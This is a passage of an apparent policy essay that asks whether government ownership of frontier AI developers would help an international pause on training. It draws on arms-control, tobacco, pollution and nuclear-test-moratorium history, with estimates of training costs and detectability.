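Inspectors who could enter Biopreparat's buildings still couldn't establish what had gone on inside, because the Soviet state controlled the staff, the records and the explanations. Hiding 10,000 chips is much harder than cleaning up germs, so inspectors should have a better chance of detecting a large training run. Research on a small cluster would be easier to hide, as Biopreparat's work was. But the case can't show that private companies would have been more honest, because the Soviet Union had no private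 drug industry to compare with Biopreparat.

### Inspecting private companies

Private owners have legal rights that can slow inspectors down. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed a law the following year to carry it out. The law requires officials to ask a site's owner or operator for consent before an international inspection. If the owner or operator refuses, officials need a judge to issue an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection, which another country can demand if it suspects a violation.

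The treaty gives a country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so the warrant rule could force the United States to violate it if a judge found the evidence too thin. Scher notes that no country has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how an American court would respond. The American law that requires the warrant also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. A president would be most likely to use that power to protect the government's own sites, so American law can block inspections of state facilities as well as private ones.

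In practice, the chemical industry has tolerated inspections. Companies pressed for limits on them to protect their trade secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe also describe, and the industry's main American trade association then supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors have visited American chemical plants since 2000.

The drug industry was less willing to accept inspections. In the 1990s, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. American drug companies feared that inspectors would steal valuable strains and production methods, and lobbied against routine visits. Russian experts had already used their turn under the 1992 arrangement to visit Pfizer plants, which reportedly hardened the industry's opposition.

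In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, saying it would endanger national security and confidential business information and would not catch cheats. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few governments had expected the United States to reject the negotiating format as well as the text. The convention still has no inspection system. Dando and Whitby (2025) think strengthening it will probably require declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

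Trade secrets were only part of the reason, because the government also had its own secrets to protect from inspectors. Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a model of a Soviet germ bomb, both for defensive research. The government would still have had secrets to protect if it had bought the drug companies.

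Private companies owned most of the relevant American plants in both industries, yet the drug companies fought inspections and the other industry accepted them. Private ownership alone therefore doesn't seem to determine whether an industry accepts inspections. Frontier developers might behave more like the drug companies, because a stolen model or training method would be very valuable to a competitor. A state owner could overrule the shareholders, but Washington would be at least as worried as they were about Chinese inspectors seeing an American model.

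### What outsiders can learn without an inspection

Private companies reveal a lot about themselves without any treaty. A company listed on an American stock exchange has to report its spending and major risks to investors. Journalists cover it closely, and staff who move to competitors take their knowledge with them. Foreign officials can use all of this without asking for access. But Congress can classify a federal laboratory's budget, and officials can prosecute staff who reveal its secrets.

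This evidence would reveal large breaches more reliably than small ones. A training run at the proposed cap would take 10^24 ÷ 10^15 = 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 280,000 chip-hours. If renting an H100 cost $2 an hour, the run would cost about $560,000, far too little to stand out in the accounts of a company worth hundreds of billions. The accounts would show the purchase of a new 100,000-chip data centre, but to detect a small run, a rival would have to rely on employees who noticed it and felt free to report it.

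The effect of state ownership on verification also depends on the country. DeepSeek is private, but it has no public shareholders to report to, and Chinese journalists can't investigate it the way American journalists can investigate OpenAI. Beijing could probably open DeepSeek's data centres to inspectors without buying the company. Nationalising Chinese developers would therefore change little for American inspectors, while nationalising American developers could deprive China of much of what it now learns from public sources.

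If the United States owned its AI laboratories, China would benefit because the American government could open them to inspection without a warrant. Washington could offer almost the same access by making inspection a condition of running a large private data centre, and investors, reporters and competitors would still scrutinise the developer. A state laboratory would come close to that level of scrutiny only if it kept its budget public, stayed out of military work and let its staff leave and speak freely. Few governments would allow this in a project they considered vital to national security.

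## Do private owners or state owners resist limits more?

Governments must agree on a limit before inspectors can check it, and people who profit from an industry usually oppose limiting it. Between the world wars, many politicians and campaigners believed that private arms makers were blocking disarmament and that governments should take over their factories. France acted on this argument, which is the closest precedent for nationalising AI developers to make a pause easier.

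### The League of Nations and private arms makers

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations to keep the peace, and its Covenant dealt with private arms makers in the same article as disarmament. In Article 8, reprinted in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations*, members agreed that private arms manufacture "is open to grave objections" and asked the League's Council how to prevent its evil effects. A League commission reported in 1921 that arms firms had spread false reports about other countries' military programmes, gained control of newspapers, formed international rings that played countries off against each other, and tried to bribe officials.

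By 1933 the world disarmament conference in Geneva was considering whether to abolish private arms manufacture. According to the League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933), Denmark, France, Poland and Spain wanted abolition. They argued that a private company has to earn a return on its capital, so it needs a growing demand for arms, which only international tension can sustain. They also thought abolition would help verification, because many companies made both weapons and civilian goods and could hide weapons production even from strict inspectors. State factories that made only weapons would be easier to tell apart from the rest of industry.

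Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States opposed abolishing private arms manufacture. They thought national laws could deal with bribery and export rules could deal with sales to the wrong buyers. They also warned that abolition would spread arms factories to more countries. International law let neutral companies, but not neutral governments, supply a country at war. Without private manufacturers, a country with no arms industry would therefore have to build one or stockpile weapons.

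Their argument most relevant to AI was about jobs. A government might struggle to shrink its own arms factories because of its obligations to the workers, whereas a private company could usually move them to civilian production. The four supporters of abolition replied that workers' representatives weren't the ones pressing governments to keep arms factories open. For AI, the jobs argument depends on what else a developer does. A company with products to sell could move its researchers to those, but a state laboratory founded to build the most capable models would have little other work for them, and its director would have good reason to oppose a halt.

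Turkey proposed international ownership instead. It wanted each production centre to make only certain weapons, so that no country could equip an army from its own factories. Turkey argued that nobody could supervise arms factories effectively while they depended on private interests or on the will of individual states. This is a fair criticism of nationalisation, which removes shareholders' interest in selling arms but not the government's interest in having them. The committee couldn't agree on either proposal, and the conference adjourned in 1934 without a treaty.

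### William Shearer at Geneva

The best-known case of private lobbying against arms limits came from the 1927 Geneva naval conference, where Britain, Japan and the United States tried to limit cruisers and other smaller warships. Three American shipbuilding companies hired a publicist, William Shearer, for $25,000 to attend. He spent six weeks there trying to keep Britain and the United States from agreeing on cruisers, according to Time's *Army & Navy*, and took credit when the conference failed.

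The arrangement became a scandal in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for another $257,655. In his *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929), President Hoover objected to companies with a financial interest in warships secretly trying to defeat arms limits. Bethlehem Steel answered that its shipbuilding manager had hired Shearer only as an observer, and that any propaganda was Shearer's own idea.

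The shipbuilders had a great deal to lose. The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found that the three largest yards had cruiser orders worth $53.7 million, which a successful conference would have cut sharply. The US Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) found that profits on cruisers ordered in 1927 ranged from 25% to 37%. Even at 25%, the orders would have brought in more than $10 million in profit, about 400 times what Shearer was to earn at Geneva.

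It is much less clear that Shearer changed the result. The Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist* reported that Shearer, under oath in 1929, no longer claimed to have broken up the conference and said no American delegate had wanted it to fail. The Navy did not deny to the Nye Committee that Shearer had held confidential Navy documents during the conference, which suggests somebody in the government was helping him. In 1930 the same three countries agreed on cruiser limits in London, although private companies still owned the yards.

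### The Nye Committee

A committee led by US Senator Gerald Nye investigated the American arms industry from 1934 to 1936. It found no record of any arms company supporting a proposal to limit armaments, and plenty of evidence that some companies had opposed almost every such proposal. When governments discussed controls on the arms trade in 1924, a Belgian licensee of the gunmaker Colt suggested ways to "wear out the bodies occupied with this question". In 1932 representatives of the chemical company du Pont helped organise opposition in the War and Navy Departments to a proposed ban on arms exports.

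These departments had their own reasons to resist. The War Department opposed an arms embargo that Hoover supported. It also encouraged companies to sell modern weapons abroad, even when this gave away military secrets, because foreign orders would keep the companies in business for the next war. The government was also a large arms maker. The Army made its own rifles, cartridges and field artillery, while the Navy made its own guns, most of its propellant powder and half of its battleships. Nationalising the private companies would have removed their lobbyists but not the officials who agreed with them.

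Press Association's *Munition Makers* reported that the committee's members were unanimous about the industry's conduct but split four to three on the remedy. The majority wanted the government to be able to build all its warships and most of its other weapons, while the minority preferred strict regulation. Cost was a large part of the majority's case. Navy yards had built cruisers for about $2 million less than private yards in 1927, and the committee feared that companies would charge whatever they liked in wartime. Congress chose embargoes and export licences instead of nationalisation.

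### Britain rejects a state monopoly

In 1935, the British government appointed a Royal Commission to consider banning private arms manufacture, either alone or with other countries. More than fifty organisations, representing over two million people, wrote in support of a ban, according to *The Arms Trade on Trial* (Arming All Sides, 2014), an account from a campaign against the arms trade.

David Lloyd George, the former prime minister, told the commission that rearmament doubled the value of holdings in an arms company and disarmament halved it. Other witnesses argued that companies created war scares to sell weapons and leaked designs to foreign governments. But Christopher Addison, who had run the Ministry of Munitions during the war, wanted a state monopoly because private companies had failed to make enough weapons until the government took control. Addison's argument resembles Aschenbrenner's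 case for a government AI project. Both expected the state to build more powerful weapons or models than private companies would, so their arguments don't support state control as a way to limit either.

The companies defended themselves badly. The chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries admitted to selling chemicals to both Japan and China while they were fighting each other, and explained, "I am not a purist in these things". One commissioner later wrote that the scandals seemed more serious after the companies gave evidence.

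Even so, the commission unanimously rejected nationalisation, mainly because the country had to be able to expand arms production quickly in an emergency. The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) explains that foreign orders kept spare factories and skilled workers available, and that civilian manufacturers could switch to weapons, as makers of car engines were already doing with aircraft engines. To have the same capacity, the state would have had to take over much of British manufacturing. The commission instead recommended limits on profits, stricter export licences and a minister with power over arms supply.

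Politics also influenced the result. German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, while the commission was still taking evidence and Britain was starting to rearm. Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary and a determined opponent of disarmament, told the commission that nationalisation would endanger national security. He then drafted the government's response, ignoring most of the commission's recommendations. In May 1937 the government accepted the commission's conclusion against a state monopoly, according to British Official Wireless' *Partial Acceptance*.

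The commission thought an international agreement to limit arms would do more than anything else to reduce the evils of the arms trade. Campaigners had hoped that nationalisation would make such an agreement possible. The commission instead put agreement first, expecting it to shrink the industry whoever owned it.

### France nationalises and rearms

France's Popular Front, a left-wing coalition, won power in 1936 and nationalised part of the arms industry that summer. Auckland Star's *State Control* (1936) reported that the Chamber of Deputies passed the bill by 484 votes to 85. New Zealand Herald's *French Armaments* (1936) expected the state to take over twelve factories completely, including ones owned by Schneider, Hotchkiss and Renault. Companies that stayed private would need a revocable licence and government permission for every foreign order.

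Édouard Daladier, the defence minister, presented the bill to the Senate as a gesture of peace. He said France wanted to show that it meant to control arms manufacture, and that other countries that wanted peace could follow its example (Evening Star's *Manufacture of Arms* (1936)). None of the other large arms-producing democracies did. Meanwhile, the same Popular Front governments were hurrying to rearm France (Theatrum Belli's *Réarmement 1936-1938*), and the newly nationalised factories made weapons for the programme.

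France had good reason to rearm because Germany was rearming, and it had no treaty on offer that nationalised factories might have helped it keep. So the French case can't show that state ownership would fail in better circumstances. But the Soviet Union, where the state owned every arms factory, also built up its forces enormously in the 1930s. Private companies lobbied hard against arms limits, sometimes dishonestly, but governments that feared their neighbours wanted more weapons even without lobbying.

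### Governments that sell cigarettes

Tobacco offers more direct evidence about governments as owners, because several of them owned cigarette companies when they joined the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty adopted in 2003 to reduce smoking. Members commit to measures such as advertising restrictions and health warnings, and Article 5.3 requires them to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. This duty is awkward for a government that owns a cigarette company, because those commercial interests are partly its own.

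Ethiopia signed the convention in 2004, but its parliament took 11 years to pass the bill. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists government ownership of the National Tobacco Enterprise, the country's only producer until 2016, as one cause of the delay. The government had long valued the company for its tax revenue and jobs. The article also lists a lack of political commitment, so it's hard to tell how much of the delay came from ownership.

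Ethiopian officials did not all view the tobacco industry as a shareholder would. *'They have a right to participate as a stakeholder'*, a study based on interviews with policymakers, found that staff at the agency responsible for tobacco control knew Article 5.3 well and saw a basic conflict with the industry. Many customs and revenue officials thought the government and the industry had a shared interest in stopping smuggling, and hardly anyone outside the health field had heard of Article 5.3. In Vietnam, where the industry is also largely state-owned, *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (Higashi, Khuong and colleagues, 2011) identified the health, trade and finance ministries as the main players in the debate over a tobacco law, which the country passed in 2012.

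Similar problems can occur when the state holds only a small stake. Bangladesh's government is a minority shareholder in British American Tobacco's local company. The country's tobacco control office has drafted rules to implement Article 5.3, but Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues (2022), in *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'*, found that progress had stalled amid heavy industry interference and close ties between officials and companies. Bangladesh is probably the nearest tobacco equivalent to a government that owns 5% of an AI developer, since private owners still run the company and lobby for it.

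Private cigarette companies have also resisted the treaty and the policies it encourages. Campins Bover, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicts of interest and the role of governments in tobacco control*, describe lobbying, political donations and manipulated research, though they write for anti-smoking organisations. Philip Morris used investment treaties to challenge packaging rules in Uruguay and Australia, and lost both cases after years of litigation. The United States, whose cigarette companies are all private, signed the tobacco treaty in 2004 but has never ratified it. China ratified it in 2005, although its state monopoly is the largest cigarette maker in the world.

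But joining a treaty is easier than carrying it out. In China, the same officials run the tobacco monopoly and regulate it, and health researchers have long blamed that arrangement for the weak warnings on Chinese cigarette packs. Hogg, Hill and Collin, who studied state-owned tobacco companies, found that state ownership can either hinder or help regulation. The government has revenue to protect, but it can also restrict its own company without facing a lawsuit from a private company like Philip Morris.

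A government that owned an AI developer would have the same mixture of motives and powers, but would be under more pressure to break an agreement. Secretly training a more capable model might give it a military advantage over the countries that stopped, whereas a country that sells more cigarettes than it promised gains some revenue and mostly harms its own citizens.

### Public and private polluters

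*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares how well public and private owners obey the same US environmental laws. The air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The statistical models control for factors such as facility size, past violations and local poverty.

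| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air pollution violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty or warning after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
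| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The gaps are modest in absolute terms. Public ownership raised the chance of each kind of air violation in a given year by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of facility that reports to the federal government, the difference in air violations was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities had too little in common.

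They explain the pattern by the politics of public budgets and punishment. A private power company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise prices or find the money. Penalties are also a weaker threat to public owners, because a fine on a city's water utility falls on the people the regulator is trying to protect, and nobody can close a city's only water supply. Public agencies also have powerful allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, won an exemption from Congress after the courts blocked its Tellico Dam under environmental law.

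The budget explanation doesn't apply well to a pause, because cancelling a training run saves money, at least at first. The punishment explanation does apply well, because the federal government could fine or shut down a private developer that broke a cap, but a fine on a federal laboratory would only move money between government accounts. Local governments owned most of the public facilities in the study, and state and federal agencies oversaw them. A federal AI laboratory would answer to the same government that enforced the cap, so officials might be even more lenient with it.

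These results also help to judge the earlier model, which gave private ownership a 10% risk of deliberate breach and state ownership a risk of 20% or 35%. If public ownership increased the risk by only 29%, the largest effect in the study, it would rise from 10% to about 13%. With the model's 5% risk of involuntary defection, the chance of compliance would be

0.95 × 0.87 ≈ 0.83,

well above the two-thirds needed to make halting worthwhile. But the temptation to miss a water test is nothing like the temptation to get ahead in a race to superintelligence, so 29% is better read as what ownership does when the stakes are low.

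Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) presents privatisation as only one possible remedy, alongside stronger incentives and more help for public agencies to comply. It doesn't conclude that governments should sell their power plants.

### What a fall in value would cost a government

How strongly a government with shares would resist a pause depends partly on how much money it would lose. In the earlier example, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value of $852 billion cost a 5% stake about $4.3 billion. A 5% stake in Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). A 10% fall in both companies would therefore cost

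0.10 × ($42.6 billion + $48.25 billion) ≈ $9.1 billion.

The federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, so the loss would be less than 0.2% of one year's revenue.

The fund that Bernie Sanders proposes would be in a very different position. Sanders's office values it at around $7 trillion, as scenarica reports, so a 10% fall would cost $700 billion, or about 14% of annual federal revenue. Suppose that the fund paid out 5% of its value each year to 340 million people. Each would receive

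0.05 × $7 trillion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,030,

and a 10% fall would cut that by about $100. A frontier training ban with no end date could easily halve the value of the companies, which would cut each payment by about $500.

However, the government already has a large claim on these companies through corporate tax. The federal rate is 21%, which leaves 79% of profits for shareholders. If a company's shares are worth the present value of its future profits after tax, the government's claim is worth

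0.21 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 27%

as much as all the shares together. For OpenAI, that comes to about $226 billion, more than five times the value of a 5% stake. A 10% fall in expected profits would cost the Treasury about $23 billion in future tax. This is a generous estimate, because companies can deduct research spending and past losses, and a company that is still losing money may pay no corporate tax for years. Even at half the amount, the tax claim would be much larger than the stake.

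The OpenAI plan's 5% stake would raise the government's share of pre-tax profits from 21% to about 25%, increasing its financial interest in the companies by about a fifth. The Sanders plan's 50% stake would raise that share to about 60%, nearly tripling the government's interest.

A government that taxes AI companies instead of owning them would still lose revenue from a halt, and a special tax on AI would make that loss bigger. This weakens one argument for taxation. Anthropic declined to discuss giving the government equity and suggested a "digital dividend" funded by a tax on the AI sector. The newsletter scenarica prefers that plan because, it argues, a government that only collects tax can still say no to the companies. If the aim is to keep the government's finances from depending on frontier training, how much it collects matters more than whether it collects tax or dividends.

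Owning shares still gives a government more reason to resist limits than tax revenue alone does. A share price can fall within minutes of an announcement, and everyone can see what the government has lost, whereas lost tax is spread over many years and hidden in total revenue. The Treasury can also collect tax from whichever companies grow when AI developers shrink, but a shareholder needs its own companies to do well.

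Small public stakes also do little to reduce private owners' resistance. If the public owned 5% of OpenAI, a 10% fall in the company's value would still cost the other shareholders about $81 billion. They would lobby against a pause as hard as before, and they could tell officials that the public would lose money too.

### France and Mistral

In 2023 France fought to protect Mistral AI, a developer in which it had hardly any financial interest. Mistral was founded in Paris that April and raised €105 million in June from a group of mostly private investors that included Bpifrance, the French public investment bank.

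That autumn the European Union was negotiating the final text of its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that Mistral and its competitors build. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Germany also had a private developer, Aleph Alpha. The three governments only partly succeeded. The December agreement kept binding rules but made them lighter for many open-source models, and this exception suited Mistral. A few days later, President Macron complained that Europe was regulating technology it might no longer be able to invent.

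Bpifrance's investment was far too small to explain this. France wanted a European company that could compete with the American developers, and Macron had praised Mistral as a sign of French talent. But private lobbying may explain as much as national pride. Mistral campaigned against the rules, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, was a former digital minister under Macron and owned shares in the company. Both influences worked in the same direction, so their effects can't be separated in this case.

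In the earlier model, income and prestige add an amount b to the value of continuing to train. Mistral's case suggests that b can be well above zero for a government that owns almost none of the developer. The rules that France opposed mostly required developers to document and test their models, and none would have stopped a training run.

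## What happened when governments limited their own nuclear tests and oil output

Governments have owned nearly everything involved in nuclear tests, including the bombs, the test sites and the laboratories. No private company could defy its government by testing a bomb, so there was much less risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, where a government is unable to deliver on its promise. When a halt failed, it was usually because a government wanted to test. In the oil industry, some governments own their producers, while others regulate private companies or leave them alone, so a joint cut in output allows a rough comparison of these arrangements.

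### The moratorium of 1958–61

By 1958 radioactive fallout from open-air nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how public pressure led to a halt in testing. At the end of March the Soviet Union announced it was stopping its tests. On August 22 President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, starting when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on October 31.

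The three governments could stop quickly because they only had to instruct their own laboratories and armed forces. But they had ten weeks' warning, and all of them fitted in more tests during September and October, including the Soviet Union, which had said in March that it was stopping. It set off two more in early November, after the talks had begun, and then stopped. A pause agreement with a start date would give AI developers the same incentive to rush their largest training runs.

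American scientists kept working just below the limit. At Los Alamos they ran hydronuclear experiments, in which a bomb's core barely starts a chain reaction and releases no more energy than about four pounds of high explosive. Eisenhower secretly approved them on the grounds that they weren't weapons tests. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker’s Interview* that the experiments taught the laboratory important things about safety.

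The nuclear test moratorium lasted 34 months and was based on declarations. Eisenhower let the American declaration lapse at the end of 1959 but still didn't test. In 1961 American officials worried that the Soviets had secretly resumed testing, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet Union publicly announced on August 30 that it would resume, and its first test followed on September 1. Other countries had two days' notice, compared with the four months that Finke recommends for leaving a pause agreement.

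In *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Kennedy replied that the United States now had to decide what its own interests required. He ordered underground tests on September 5, after three Soviet explosions. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union carried out 31 tests over three months, including the largest explosion in history. Designing and preparing that many tests takes more than a few weeks, so Soviet laboratories must have been getting ready while the moratorium still held. Kennedy tried diplomacy first, and the United States did not resume atmospheric testing until April 25, 1962.

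Other Soviet preparations were more ambiguous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Underground Nuclear Testing at Novaya Zemlya* dates the first test tunnels at that Arctic site to 1960. Digging them broke no promise. The Soviet Union didn't test underground there until 1964, but an outsider who saw the tunnels in 1960 could not have known that testing was four years away.

In the six years up to 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 1961 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons. The halt in between may have postponed many of the tests it seemed to prevent. It is a precedent for Finke's worry that developers would spend a pause preparing for its end, and in this case the developers were state-owned.

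### Laboratories that lobbied their owner

The federal government owns the American weapons laboratories' land, buildings and equipment and pays for their work, while contractors employ the staff and run the sites. For more than half a century, the University of California ran both laboratories that design nuclear explosives, Los Alamos and Livermore. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-267*, from 1997, lists Livermore's director under the university's name. If the government bought an AI developer, it might well choose this arrangement, which resembles what Schneier and Sanders have in mind.

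Laboratory directors still took part in politics under federal ownership. In July 1958, Edward Teller, who directed Livermore, and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then owned the laboratories, sent a message to the commission's chairman (reprinted in State Department 1958). They feared that public opposition to fallout would force a complete end to testing, so they proposed two ways to reduce fallout. Each superpower could limit its fallout to the equivalent of one megaton of fission a year, or both could ban fallout beyond the test sites and continue testing underground. Either plan would let the laboratories keep developing tactical weapons and lighter missile warheads.

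Eisenhower chose a full halt anyway, and Teller kept fighting it. In *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, Strauss (1958), the commission's previous chairman, records that Teller visited him that December and wanted to speak out publicly against the Geneva talks. Strauss pointed out that Teller ran a government laboratory and might lose his job. Teller was ready to resign if asked. He was due to see the vice president that afternoon, which suggests that a state employee with a secret technology to explain can get a hearing from senior officials without a public campaign.

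Scientists from both sides concluded at Geneva that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Teller later told Strauss that new data showed underground tests as large as 20 kilotons could escape detection. American negotiators came to share this more pessimistic view, which complicated the talks for years and, according to Burr and Montford, turned out to be wrong. Although the government owned the laboratories, its officials still depended on them, or on other weapons experts, to learn what a ban would risk. Norris's point that companies can know more than the officials overseeing them applies to government laboratories too.

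In 1963 the superpowers settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, much like the second option in Teller's message. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition would have defeated the treaty in the Senate, supported it on conditions that included continued underground testing. Teller still attacked the treaty. An AI laboratory facing a pause could likewise offer to give up what frightens the public most, such as releasing powerful models, while continuing to train them.

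Soviet leaders faced the same kind of pressure. Burr and Montford write that the military pushed Khrushchev to end the moratorium, and Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes weapons establishments pushing to resume testing from the start of the moratorium. The lobbying continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and The Moscow Times' *Test Ban Challenged* quotes Radiy Ilkayev, a leading expert at Russia's federal nuclear centre, complaining that politicians had forced the later test ban on the scientists.

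### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests again on August 6, 1985 and invited the United States to follow. The Reagan administration kept testing and argued that verification had to improve first. A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), tried to weaken that argument by placing American instruments next to the main Soviet test site.

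*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) reports that the NRDC proposed the project to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on May 22, 1986, that the Soviet government approved it within a week, and that the first monitoring station was running by July 9. By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. The NRDC expected the permanent instruments, at the bottom of 300-foot boreholes, to detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons (*Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*, 1986). Seven weeks from proposal to working station is very fast for foreign monitoring of a secret weapons programme, and it was possible because one government controlled the land, the scientists and the army.

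The same control let Moscow switch the stations off. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, after a 19-month pause, and from then on required the stations to shut down around each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments and returned the day after the explosion. Getting the scientists back to restart the equipment took so long that the stations were down about half the time. Thomas Cochran, who had negotiated the project for NRDC, didn't think the shutdowns ruined it, because the aim was to show that the stations could detect unannounced tests. The shutdowns also gave the Americans advance notice of announced tests.

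The US government told the Soviet seismologists that they could visit the planned stations in Nevada only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the measuring method that the administration favoured. If they refused, they could stay in the country for only seven days. Both governments owned their test sites, but the Soviet government used that control to let foreign scientists in while the US government used it to keep them away, mostly because only the Soviet government wanted a test ban at the time.

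The project did affect American politics. On August 8, 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC credits the seismic stations with winning over several moderate members, although it had an obvious interest in believing this. Negotiators dropped the measure before it could become law.

The stations also helped with an older dispute. Measuring tests from a distance can produce false accusations as well as missed breaches. Seismic waves travel better through the rock under the Kazakh site than through Nevada's, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from abroad than an equal American one. Cochran says this had led Washington to overestimate Soviet tests and accuse Moscow of breaking an agreed limit of 150 kilotons.

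### Paying laboratories not to test

After an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked in 1989, protests closed the test site there. In October 1991 Gorbachev declared another moratorium, which Boris Yeltsin extended. According to *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel 2019), Congress responded in 1992 by suspending American tests for nine months. The law allowed up to 15 more tests before September 30, 1996, to fix specific safety or reliability problems, and required a complete halt after that if other countries had stopped. President George H. W. Bush signed it very reluctantly.

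The nuclear testing programme was state-owned, but its chief executive did not want to stop, so Congress had to legislate to stop it. State ownership made the legislation simple, because the ban was an amendment to the bill that funded the laboratories and nobody else could pay for a nuclear test. A private AI developer could continue with its investors' money unless a law prohibited the training itself.

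In the spring of 1993, the laboratories asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests, including three for Britain. O'Leary surprised her staff by asking for a proper review. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who opposed testing, and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, told her that the technical reasons for testing were weak. As von Hippel remembers it, the director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, then suggested in effect that the laboratories could accept a halt if they got as much money for not testing as for testing.

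President Clinton sided with O'Leary against the secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and in July he extended the halt. The laboratories got their money through a new programme called stockpile stewardship, which would keep existing weapons reliable using computer simulations and small experiments. The White House set a minimum weapons budget of $3.6 billion a year. Livermore received a giant laser facility costing $3.5 billion, which von Hippel calls a lifeline for a laboratory that some officials considered redundant. By 2019 the weapons budget was well above its Cold War level, although the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80%. Von Hippel doesn't blame the stewardship programme for all of this growth. He suggests that general dysfunction at the responsible agency and the "profit-seeking consortia" that now run the laboratories also contributed.

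The money mattered because the directors nearly had a veto. In 1995 General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked them whether they absolutely had to test to keep the weapons safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he couldn't say they did, but he also couldn't promise that the weapons would stay reliable without tests. In his interview, Hecker says he believes Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the directors had insisted on it. Clinton announced a complete ban that August, with guarantees that included strong funding for the laboratories, readiness to resume testing and a yearly report on whether each weapon still worked.

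China and France hurried to finish their own tests. China tested eight times between October 1993 and July 1996, and France six times in 1995 and 1996. American satellites had spotted preparations for the first Chinese test, and Clinton had threatened to prepare for new American tests if another country broke the moratorium. Clinton did not resume testing, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

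The generous budget did not secure lasting support. When the Senate debated the treaty in 1999, Sandia's director called it a bad idea, and Hecker thinks the other two directors failed to distance themselves from that view. Senators heard that the laboratories opposed the treaty, which made it easier to reject. The treaty did not get even a simple majority. Republican opponents also distrusted other countries' promises and the means of verifying them, so the treaty might have failed whatever the directors said.

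### Tests too small to identify

The test ban has not entered into force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't. But the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) finds that no state is openly violating it, and since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested openly. A worldwide sensor network is already running and works better than the treaty's negotiators expected.

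Very small explosions remain hard to confirm. Earlier in 2026 the United States accused China of a secret low-yield test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. Data from the network and from other civilian stations are inconclusive. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit the site at short notice. A government can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States recently blew up a tunnel with ordinary explosives to learn how to recognise decoupled tests.

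President Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear testing "on an equal basis", so a suspected breach that nobody can confirm could end a halt that has lasted since 1992. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the American and Chinese governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. If the visits go ahead, they would give officials from both countries experience, at government-owned sites, of the kind of access that a pause on AI training would need.

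### OPEC's quotas

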